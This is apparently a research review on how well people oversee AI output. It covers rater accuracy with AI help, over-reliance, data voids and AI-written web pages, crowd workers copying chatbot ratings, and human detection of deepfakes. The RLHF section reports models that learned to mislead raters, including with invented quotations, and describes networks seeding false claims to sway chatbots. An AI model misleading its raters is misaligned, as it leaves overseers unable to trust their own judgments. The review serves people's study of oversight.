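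In their first study, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people without web access each discuss four questions with GPT-3.5, an older model that was right on three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose from about 55 per cent before the conversation to 71 per cent after it, still below the model's 75 per cent. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. Their overall accuracy was not significantly different, but they did better than the other half on the questions the model had got wrong. Many who caught an error did so by getting the model to contradict itself, which would not work on a model that is consistently wrong.

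Earlier work by Bowman and colleagues was more hopeful, reporting in 2022 that people who questioned a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data on factual questions, they found that longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. In the original data, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong. People may have mostly answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest, which would explain this pattern. That strategy works only while people know things that the model does not.

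### Sending the doubtful cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a task much closer to everyday rating. They took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini had given real users and asked people to judge whether each one was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated every sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. The participants were recruited online and could search the web. They averaged two to three minutes per sentence and were right 75.1 per cent of the time.

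An AI rater was right on 87.7 per cent of the same sentences. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that produced this verdict. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 60 per cent of those runs and "inaccurate" in the rest, the final verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.6.

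Higher confidence did go with higher accuracy, so the researchers could use it to divide up the work. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used people's ratings for the other 280 sentences. The AI was right on only 60.5 per cent of those 280, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3 per cent. The published figures imply that the AI was right on about 92.4 per cent of the 1,638 sentences it kept, which gives an overall accuracy of

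$$\frac{1638\times 92.4\% + 280\times 71.3\%}{1918}\approx 89.3\%$$

The raters improved the combined result even though they were less accurate than the AI overall, because they were more accurate than the AI on the sentences they received. When they could also see evidence that the AI had gathered, the combined accuracy reached 91.3 per cent, which is about 69 more correct verdicts than the AI produced alone.

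The exact gain may not carry over to other data, because Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. The method also needs an AI rater whose confidence reflects how often it is right, and many AI raters may lack this.

### Evidence without verdicts

Jain and colleagues tested what kind of help works best by comparing ten groups of about 72 raters each. One group received no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. Some saw only the search results, while others also saw the quotations, the AI's reasoning, its verdicts or its confidence. One group saw an argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not.

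Only one kind of help significantly improved accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences, and that was showing the search results together with the selected quotations. The reason becomes clear when the sentences are split by whether the AI's own verdict was right:

| What raters saw | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
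| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45 per cent figure is calculated from the other two in its row and is not itself published. Raters who saw verdicts did very well when the AI was right and much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. This is *over-reliance*, which means trusting an assistant so much that one repeats its mistakes. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations had to reach their own conclusion. They kept much of the benefit when the AI was right and did not do measurably worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

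Evidence alone did significantly better than a verdict with a confidence score or the two opposing cases. But its lead over the other kinds of help, including the full output in the last row, could be due to chance.

The table also suggests why evidence and routing work well together. If its percentages held for sentences of any difficulty, showing raters the AI's verdict would beat showing them evidence alone only where the AI was right more than about 74 per cent of the time. Above about 76 per cent, accepting the verdict without asking a rater would be better still. That would leave almost no sentences for which raters should see the verdict. Nobody has tested whether the percentages hold across difficulty levels, and raters may well respond differently to easier sentences.

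Financial incentives did little here too. Jain and colleagues offered some raters double pay for getting at least 80 per cent of their verdicts right. Among these raters, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were still much less accurate when the AI was wrong than those who had no help.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar pattern when people checked AI answers against documents. Participants judged facts that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals, and about 30 per cent of the facts were wrong. Some participants had the full article, some had the three most relevant paragraphs, and some had an AI explanation of the extracted fact. Those with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as those with the full article, and took less time. Those with the explanations also took less time, but were less likely to notice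 errors.

That experiment may exaggerate the danger of explanations, because Irons and colleagues told the AI to justify each extracted fact, including the false ones. But a similar risk exists outside the experiment, because a system that explains its own answer will usually argue for it.

### How practice changed the results

Jain and colleagues later repeated the test with the same pool of raters, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. On the 280 doubtful sentences, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the AI's full output, with its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered accuracy from 74.1 per cent without help to 70.0 per cent.

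One likely reason is that the AI was right on only about six in ten of these sentences, so following it reduced raters' accuracy more as their own judgment improved with practice. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

Practice may also have raised the 91.3 per cent figure. The aided raters behind it worked later than the unaided raters behind the 89.3 per cent figure, and some had taken part in earlier rounds. In the final round, when aided and unaided raters worked at the same time, the combined accuracy was 90.5 per cent with evidence and 90.3 per cent without it. Sending doubtful cases to people was still more accurate than using the AI alone, but showing them evidence added only 0.2 percentage points.

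These findings should make developers cautious about choosing a rating interface once and keeping it, because help that benefits new raters may hold back experienced ones. The AI rater was also an older model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the sentences came from late 2023 and early 2024. People would probably outperform a stronger AI on fewer cases, and those cases might be harder for people too.

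### Models trained to win approval

The experiments described so far used answers from AI models that had not been trained to win the raters' approval. The 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues did include such training, and found that RLHF raised raters' overall error rate as well as their acceptance of wrong answers. On questions about long stories, the error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent when the reward model had learned from human judgments on the same kind of task, and from 40.8 to 48.2 per cent when it was based on general public votes. For computer programs, the error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent.

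The story questions had two options, so an error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than chance. The raters could consult the story, but they had only three minutes to search about 5,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). The trained model sometimes invented quotations and statistics in its arguments, and one rater who agreed with a wrong answer gave the invented statistics as a reason. In the programming task, raters could write their own tests and run the code, but some faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote.

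Researchers often cited these results as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training setup. The software cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before passing it to the model, and in about 87 per cent of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could reward arguments that sounded convincing but could not check whether they were true.

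Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the reward model based on public votes, this time with the full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they brought back the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy was again close to chance, but there was still no reward hacking. So missing information explains the failure to learn, but it does not fully explain why the original model became misleading.

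The critics did not collect new human ratings or repeat the training that had raised the error rate to 58.5 per cent, although the reward model used in that training had also lacked the stories. In the programming task, roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, a milder form of the same fault. The critics say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result.

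The forum version also includes a reply from the original team, who point out that common training software shortens texts in this way. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real raters with little time cannot check long documents. That is a fair description of some rating work, but it does not justify treating the experiment as a test of standard RLHF, since a careful developer would make sure the model being trained could see what it needed to answer.

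The human ratings show only that people who had the source in front of them but little time approved many wrong answers, and approved more of them when the arguments were more polished. The experiment does not establish how often normal training produces such arguments.

### What a worse web could change

Outside evidence helped raters in some of these experiments and misled them in others. It helped when raters saw relevant passages and had to draw their own conclusions. It was less useful when they already had an answer in mind or when the evidence came with a verdict. None of the experiments varied the quality of the sources. Recchia and colleagues and Jain and colleagues used the web unaltered, while Irons and colleagues and Wen and colleagues gave people genuine texts. Experiments in which people researched false news stories bear more directly on source quality, but those people were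 not judging AI answers.

Any prediction about a more polluted web is therefore an inference, but the results suggest that pollution would worsen an existing weakness in raters who do their own research. People already became more confident in wrong answers while searching a web that nobody had altered to deceive them. If more pages repeated the AI's mistakes, a rater looking for agreement would find it sooner.

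Showing evidence without verdicts might also become less safe. In the DeepMind experiments, the quotations did no harm when the AI's verdict was wrong, perhaps because many of them were still accurate and useful. Software checked that every quotation came word for word from a web page, so a quotation from a fabricated page would pass. The raters' instructions warned them that the software did not check whether the page was true.

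The greater risk may be in how the system chooses which sentences people review. The AI's confidence measured how much its runs agreed, and all of them searched the same web. If a false page ranked first in the search results, most runs could reach the same wrong verdict. The system would then record high confidence and accept the verdict automatically, without a person seeing the sentence.

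## AI-generated text in raters' sources and in the ratings

Text of unknown origin can get into a model's training in two ways. A rater may find it online while checking an answer, in which case the rater is honest but may be relying on bad evidence. A rater may also ask a chatbot to make the judgment and submit its answer. That answer may be right, but the developer mistakes it for the human judgment it is paying for.

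### Searching for false news

The best evidence on how poor search results affect people's judgment comes from studies of news. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged whether popular articles were true. The researchers used professional fact-checkers' most common verdict on each article as the correct answer.

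In the first experiment, people saw articles within 48 hours of publication, and the researchers encouraged a random subset of them to search online before judging whether an article was true. This raised the share of people who rated a false article true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19 per cent. In the next three experiments, people judged an article before and after searching, and the relative increases were between 18 and 22 per cent. The effect was also present for articles published three to six months earlier, when fact-checkers had had time to respond. In the second experiment, 17.6 per cent of the people who had correctly called an article false switched to true after searching, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly called it true switched to false.

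Searching also raised belief in true articles, though not always by as much:

| Experiment | False articles rated true (points) | True articles rated true (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. Same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. As 2, months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. As 2, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
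| 5. Separate groups, search required | +10.7 | +15 | +4.3 |

The last column is a simple subtraction that shows how much searching widened or narrowed the gap between people's acceptance of true and false articles. The increases for true articles in the second and fourth experiments could be due to chance. Searching mainly made people more likely to believe whatever they were checking if they had not yet given an answer, but it seems to have made those who had already answered slightly worse at telling true from false.

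### Data voids

Aslett and colleagues attribute the effect on false articles to *data voids*, search topics with so few reliable pages that poor or false ones rank high. Breaking news creates them because fact-checks arrive late, if at all. Publishers can also create one by coining a phrase that no reliable outlet uses and repeating it across many sites. Anyone who searches for the phrase then finds several pages that seem to confirm one another.

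In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the top ten Google results that people saw. The researchers graded the sites with scores from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. Among people who searched about a false article, 38 per cent saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15 per cent for true articles. Belief in false articles rose among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the study because the researchers did not assign the results at random, and people who get unreliable results may differ in other ways.

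When people pasted in the false article's headline or web address, 77 per cent of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21 per cent of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches for "famine" that included the word "engineered" returned an unreliable site 63 per cent of the time, while those without it never did.

A rater who pastes a sentence from an AI answer into a search engine does much the same thing. If the model took an odd phrase from a false page, the search may lead back to that page. Aslett and colleagues' participants were ordinary survey-takers, and a paid rater may search more carefully. But the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study also grew more confident in wrong answers, even after 20 minutes of research on each question.

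### How much of the web is AI-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24 per cent of the web pages that crawlers can reach contained text written or edited by AI. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026. It corrects for the errors of two AI detectors, partly by checking how often they flagged pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. Since early 2025 the share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before.

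*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower figure of 10 per cent for English-language pages in July 2026, although the share is more than a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release. The researchers used one of the same detectors but counted the pages it flagged without correcting for its errors, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

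The share of new articles written mainly by AI may have stopped growing. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which found that this share had stayed near 50 per cent for more than a year. The AI-written share of all web pages can still rise, because so many existing pages predate chatbots.

Raters choose which pages to read, and AI text is less common in the places they are most likely to trust. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6 per cent of pages from the most heavily linked sites and 27.5 per cent of pages from the least linked. Bestvater and colleagues found it on only about 1 per cent of pages from American universities and government bodies.

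Search engines return some AI-written pages. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025 and found that 13.6 per cent of the sites they could classify were mostly AI-written. For 44 per cent of the questions, at least one of these sites was in the top ten results, and Bing ranked them only slightly lower than other sites. Google may filter out more AI-written pages. In Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, 14 per cent of the articles in Google's results were AI-written, but only 7 per cent of those in first place were.

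These counts may already be too low. He and Govindan's method, which uses a free detector, missed all 67 sites they made with a commercial AI site builder in September 2026. A proprietary detector caught them all, but using it would have cost over 300 times as much.

However, AI-generated text can be accurate. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) classified about 35 per cent of new websites in mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. They did not find significantly more factual errors in months with more AI text, though with only 33 monthly samples, the test could have missed a modest rise. Three-quarters of the American adults they surveyed thought they were seeing more false information as AI content spread.

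Dolezal and colleagues did find that AI-written sites were a third more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were. This could mislead a rater even if each page is as accurate as before, because people treat agreement between sources as confirmation. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a page would repeat it 60 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. One page that repeats it raises the odds to 3 to 1. Three pages whose writers reached it separately raise them to

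$$3^3 = 27 \text{ to } 1,$$

or about 96 per cent. If a model wrote the second and third pages from the first, the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. A rater who can't tell which of these happened will be much too confident.

### Pages written to mislead chatbots

Some publishers appear to write mainly for machines. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model, the Russian Pravda network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get its claims into AI training data. The paper cites a NewsGuard audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Other false stories reach chatbots less directly. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes how stories from the Russian operation Storm-1516 pass through so many fringe outlets that they eventually appear in search results.

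Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller problem. They gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. According to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5 per cent of the responses repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked websites. Alyukov and colleagues think such references can arise because credible pages are missing, and they found little evidence that Russia had succeeded in "grooming" the models.

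The choice of questions may explain much of the difference between 5 per cent and a third. NewsGuard tested claims that the network had deliberately spread, and these are more likely to fall into a data void. A developer cannot tell from either figure how often a rater's questions would fall into one.

AI raters that search the web probably share this weakness. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a parent who asks whether a supplement called "Ulvexa" is safe for a child. A model is unlikely to have learned anything about such an obscure product in training, so it searches, and whoever wrote the few available pages largely determines the answer. More ordinary questions also lead to AI-written sources. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 real queries about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines, and about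 16 per cent of the sources the engines cited were AI-generated.

These audits tested chatbots alone, and a person using a chatbot to check a claim might notice a bad source. But participants in Recchia and colleagues' study were less accurate after questioning GPT-3.5 than GPT-3.5 was by itself, which is some reason to doubt that people would catch the chatbot's errors.

Specialists also miss invented sources. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted after peer review in 2025 at the machine learning conference NeurIPS and at USENIX Security contained at least two references that an AI had probably made up. Naito thinks courts and patent offices are vulnerable to a similar overload, because anyone can submit documents and AI lets people produce them faster than officials can check them.

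### When a model supplies the rating

Crowd workers usually earn a fixed amount per task, so using a chatbot that answers in seconds raises their hourly pay. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of crowd workers used language models for writing tasks. It also cites a later study in which 34 per cent of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific admitted using one for open-ended questions. Both figures concern writing, and a rater who only has to click on the better of two answers saves less time by asking a chatbot, unless the answers are long or difficult.

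Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written responses from crowd workers, 58 had done so to evaluate model outputs, and 44 had noticed workers using AI. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60 per cent had noticed this, which may mean that newer researchers overlook it. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

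The 44 researchers who noticed AI use relied mostly on weak clues. Nearly two-thirds mentioned an AI-like style, and the same number mentioned suspiciously fast work. Only five used automated detectors. Most had expected the problem and usually took precautions such as warnings and attention checks (questions that catch people who are not reading). Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Westwood as finding that AI-generated responses can pass standard quality checks. Some researchers disabled copying and pasting, but a determined worker can get around that.

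A rating gives a requester even less evidence of AI use than written text does, because it has no writing style to examine. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could replace one member of a group of human annotators without changing how much the group agreed. For film ratings, the model was statistically equivalent to a person. The test did not establish equivalence for political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, but this does not show that the model would stand out from the human annotators.

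Whether AI use makes the ratings worse depends on the task. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the AI rater was more accurate than the unaided participants, so a worker who secretly copied its ratings would have improved the data. But a developer can get AI ratings more cheaply by running the model itself. Developers pay people to catch what the model misses, and workers who copy its ratings cannot do that. Copied ratings also agree with one another, so the usual agreement checks may make the copiers look like the best workers.

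### Scoring what a worker adds

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to find copied ratings without knowing the right answers. It measures how much workers agree beyond what a model's answers would explain, and needs only their choices. The procedure has four steps:

1. The requester asks a language model the same questions and groups them by its answer, $Z$.
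2. Within each group, the requester works out which pairs of answers count as agreement. Answers $h$ and $l$ from two workers count if they occur together on the same question more often than chance would predict:

$$P(h,l \mid Z=k) - P(h \mid Z=k)\,P(l \mid Z=k) > 0$$

3. A worker gains a point for agreeing with a randomly chosen colleague on a question. The worker loses a point if the same answer also agrees with what the colleague said about a *different* question from the group.
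4. The worker's score is the average of these gains and losses, with each group weighted by how common its model answer is.

The deduction in the third step cancels any agreement that comes only from following the model. Suppose answer A is better on 70 per cent of the questions where the model chose it. Two careful workers who each identify the better answer 80 per cent of the time will agree on 68 per cent of these questions. Their answers to different questions will match 53 per cent of the time, so their expected score is 0.68 minus 0.53, or about 0.15.

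Someone who copies the model always chooses A in this group. Their answers match a careful colleague's 62 per cent of the time, whether the two are answering the same question or different ones, so the score is zero. Two copiers always match in both cases, so they also score zero. If the requester simply counted agreements, copiers in this example would outscore careful workers once they made up more than about 14 per cent of the workforce.

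The example assumes that the copiers' model gives exactly the same answers as the requester's. In practice, a model's answers vary between runs, and workers may use different models. Zhang and colleagues can guarantee that almost no form of cheating is profitable if a copied answer adds almost no information about the truth or about other copied answers beyond what the requester's model answer already provides. This condition generally failed in their tests, even when every answer came from the same model.

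A weaker condition held more often. It requires careful workers' choices to be more closely related to each other than copied choices are to each other or to careful ones, after controlling for the answers the requester gets from a model. The condition generally held when the requester used the same model as the copiers. A requester who doesn't know which model they used can score each worker against several models and keep the lowest score.

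The weaker condition covers only simple cheating, in which a worker judges some questions honestly and copies or guesses the rest. It gives no guarantee against a worker who forms an opinion and then blends it with the model's. Many raters who consult a chatbot may do this, perhaps without thinking of it as cheating.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ratings of social media comments and on 10,461 comparisons between AI answers, the kind of data that developers use for RLHF. They replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or usually gave the most common answer. On the AI comparisons, the method scored an original worker above a cheater about 85 per cent of the time on average, compared with 70 per cent for the best existing methods. The improvement was only one or two percentage points on the social media comments.

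Some original workers still scored below the average cheater, so a requester who dismissed everyone with a low score would dismiss honest people too. The simulated cheaters were also simpler than many real ones, and the models are now old. Zhang and colleagues warn that as models improve, the agreement left over between people may reflect shared mistakes instead of the truth, and the method would reward those mistakes. A false web page could have the same effect today. If several raters believed it and the requester's model did not, the method would treat their agreement as valuable information that only people could supply.

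### Expert raters, source lists and better search

Developers could hire vetted specialists instead of anonymous crowd workers. Zhang and colleagues' data offer some evidence that experts supply judgments a model cannot. At first, GPT-4's choices were more closely related to human choices than two experts' choices were to each other. After the researchers accounted for what a separate set of GPT-4 answers could explain, the relationship between the experts' choices was the stronger of the two.

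But experts use chatbots too. Naito cites an estimate that 21 per cent of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference, were entirely AI-written. Naito also cites research on time pressure, which found that patent examiners search less and grant more patents, of lower average validity, when promotion leaves them fewer hours for each application. A developer that replaces crowd workers with experts but keeps the same deadlines may therefore gain less than it expects.

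Another option is to limit raters to a list of approved sources. The low rates of AI text on university and government sites suggest that this would keep much of it out, and a list can also exclude sites known to be unreliable. *TildeOpen LLM* describes doing this for training data, removing the Pravda network and other blacklisted sites. A rater would find nothing on a topic with no approved source, but that is better than finding a false page, as long as the instructions allow "cannot tell" as an answer.

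Lists of trusted sites go out of date. About two-thirds of the mostly AI-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023, and some had changed hands. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. These lists also leave out accurate pages from obscure publishers, which may be the only pages on a specialised question.

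Better search engines would help only to a limited extent. In Aslett and colleagues' fifth experiment, people who saw only very reliable results were about as likely to believe false articles as people who had not searched. Good results seem to have prevented the harm from searching without correcting the original mistake.

Raters can also get better results from their current search engines by describing a claim in their own words instead of pasting it in. This takes almost no extra effort, but only about 9 per cent of the searches in that experiment used the headline or web address. If those searches had returned unreliable sites at the same rate as the rest, the share of all searches returning an unreliable site would have fallen only from about 26 to 21 per cent.

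## Telling synthetic images, video and audio from genuine recordings

A rater can look up a suspicious sentence, but people mostly judge a photograph or a recording by looking or listening. Raters do this when they score the output of image and video generators, but they know that all of it is synthetic and only have to choose the better or more realistic result. Investigators and reporters who watch footage of an incident, such as a crash involving a self-driving car, have to decide whether it is real. Users, auditors and courts receive screenshots and recordings as proof of what a chatbot wrote or an agent did.

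Overseers who accept a fake image or recording may shut down an AI system that works properly or miss a failure that the fake conceals, while rejecting a genuine one may leave a real failure uninvestigated.

### Images

In 2024 Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found that people were near chance overall at detecting deepfakes. Manipulated videos were harder to identify than authentic ones, according to the summary of their results in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026). *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still images of faces, with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1 per cent, and people did better on real faces than on fake ones. Results varied widely between studies, so these averages are a poor guide to how well people will do on any particular set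 of images.

In two recent experiments, people differed widely in how accurately they told AI-generated portraits from photographs. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, had 1,664 volunteers judge 20 portraits each, half of them photographs and half made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. The volunteers were right 85.2 per cent of the time. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, ran a similar test with 165 people, who were right only 54 per cent of the time.

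Part of the gap probably arises because Pavão ran each prompt several times in the image generator Midjourney v7 and kept the most realistic results. The photographs also came from different collections, which may explain some of the difference. A forger would also keep the best of several attempts, so the lower figure is the safer one for an investigator to assume.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, studied the kind of picture people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 genuine photographs and had six image generators recreate each one from a written description. Then 136 adults, who were not required to have forensic training, each judged ten genuine and ten synthetic images. Participants mistook 34.6 per cent of the synthetic images for genuine and 35.8 per cent of the genuine ones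 for synthetic, excluding the 5 per cent of answers that were "unsure".

Participants caught 93.0 per cent of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5 per cent of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the hardest generator to detect. Even with that generator, they had some ability to tell synthetic images from genuine ones, though not much, with a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 0.33. They wrongly flagged 35.8 per cent of genuine images, and people who could not tell the difference at all would flag synthetic images at the same rate. Tan and colleagues describe the 48.5 per cent figure as indistinguishable from chance, but that wrongly takes chance to be 50 per cent.

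The subject of the picture mostly affected how suspicious people were. They rejected 51.3 per cent of genuine receipts and missed 29.1 per cent of fake ones. With pictures of damaged electronics, they rejected 31.2 per cent of genuine images and missed 43.1 per cent of fakes. Sensitivity was similar for receipts (about 0.52) and electronics (about 0.66), but the criterion ($c$) rose from −0.29 to 0.16.

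Participants who mistook genuine receipts for fakes often pointed to creases, warped paper or uneven alignment, which are normal in printed receipts. An auditor could make the same mistake with a badly scanned log or a cropped screenshot, although the study did not test screenshots.

### Video

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 genuine and 18 AI-generated clips without sound. Viewers correctly identified as AI-generated 79 per cent of the clips that a model had animated from a still image, 49 per cent of genuine clips that a model had extended beyond the original frame, and 43 per cent of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from a text prompt. They also called 36 per cent of the genuine clips AI-generated, so their sensitivity (d′) to Veo's clips was only about 0.18, where 0 means no ability to tell them from genuine footage. Each technique contributed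 six clips, so these figures may reflect the particular clips as much as the techniques.

Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that viewers were biased towards assuming videos were synthetic. Their overall figures do not support this, because viewers called only about 46 per cent of the clips AI-generated when half were. The conclusion does fit the results for genuine nature footage, which viewers accepted as real only 48 per cent of the time.

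Newer generators have made fake videos harder to spot. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), students watched silent five-second clips, each showing one person speaking. Some were genuine and the rest came from seven recent generators, including Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. The same sessions included clips from two other deepfake collections. Participants caught 74.5 and 69.8 per cent of the fakes in those collections but only 52.6 per cent of the new ones. In each of the three collections, they mistook between 24 and 27 per cent of the genuine clips for fakes.

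Footage of an accident or attack is closer to what someone investigating an AI-related incident might receive. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had nine generators continue genuine crisis videos from their first frames. Twenty reviewers recognised 60.3 per cent of the generated clips and mistook 22.8 per cent of the genuine ones for generated. They recognised only 40.7 per cent of the clips made by Seedance 2.0. Of the roughly 16,000 generated clips, 633 were each accepted as real by five reviewers in a row.

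Videos also lose quality as people repost them. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated repeated rounds of social media compression on video clips, then showed 22 of them to 212 students and 13 AI specialists. Across both groups, viewers identified 44.5 per cent of the fakes and mistook 33.1 per cent of the genuine clips for fakes.

In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), by contrast, people correctly identified deepfake videos in 282 of 390 judgments and mistook genuine ones for fakes in 82 of 390. They were less accurate on the deepfakes than on the genuine videos, but just as confident.

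The table gives sensitivity and criterion for each study, calculated from its published rates. A positive criterion means that people leaned towards accepting items as genuine.

| Material | Fakes caught | Genuine items rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits (Kim and Kim) | about 85% | about 14% | 2.1 | 0.02 |
| Hand-picked portraits (Pavão) | 51.8% | 44.2% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Photographs for disputes (Tan and colleagues) | 65.4% | 35.8% | 0.76 | −0.02 |
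| Film, history and nature clips (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 57% | 36% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| People speaking (Shykula and colleagues) | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Crisis footage (Liang and colleagues) | 60.3% | 22.8% | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| Recompressed videos (Liu and colleagues) | 44.5% | 33.1% | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Deepfake videos (*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*) | 72.3% | 21.0% | 1.40 | 0.11 |

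Most of these values are well below the baseline evaluator's 1.68 in the earlier example. They are also rough, because pooling people with different thresholds tends to lower $d'$.

Viewers' criterion can be positive because the fakes are convincing, even if the viewers are not especially trusting. In Shykula and colleagues' study, the criterion was 0.32 for the new clips and close to zero for the two other collections. Participants rejected genuine clips at nearly the same rate in all three collections, so their standards had barely changed. The criterion was higher for the new clips because it is measured from a midpoint that shifts when fakes are more convincing. An organisation that saw its reviewers' criterion rise could wrongly blame carelessness.

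### Voices

Results for audio vary just as widely. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted about 73 per cent of deepfakes. In a later study with a commercial voice-cloning system, people correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time. They also thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80 per cent of the time.

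In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings that they thought were synthetic. The participants did worse than chance at detecting fully synthetic speech, yet they rated the sound quality of genuine and synthetic speech differently. They may have heard a difference without taking it as a sign of forgery.

Recordings that mix genuine and fake speech may be harder still to detect. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many studies find accuracy between 60 and 80 per cent, but the lowest figure it found was 16 per cent, for partly fake speech. This is a concern for recorded testimony, where changing a few words may change the meaning.

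### Why detectors and people make different mistakes

Many automated detectors look for faint patterns that generators leave in fine detail. Social media platforms discard much of that detail when they compress uploaded videos. Liu and colleagues measured the effect with the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine video, which is 0.5 for guessing. One of the best detectors fell from 0.93 to almost 0.5 after five rounds of compression.

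Ordinary cameras cause the opposite error, in which detectors flag genuine videos as fake. Autofocus that hunts back and forth, sensor noise and the skewing of fast-moving objects can resemble signs of AI generation. Another leading detector wrongly flagged genuine videos at a rate 39 percentage points higher when the videos had such effects. When Liu and colleagues set each of 18 detectors to wrongly flag only 1 per cent of genuine videos, none caught more than 15 per cent of the fakes.

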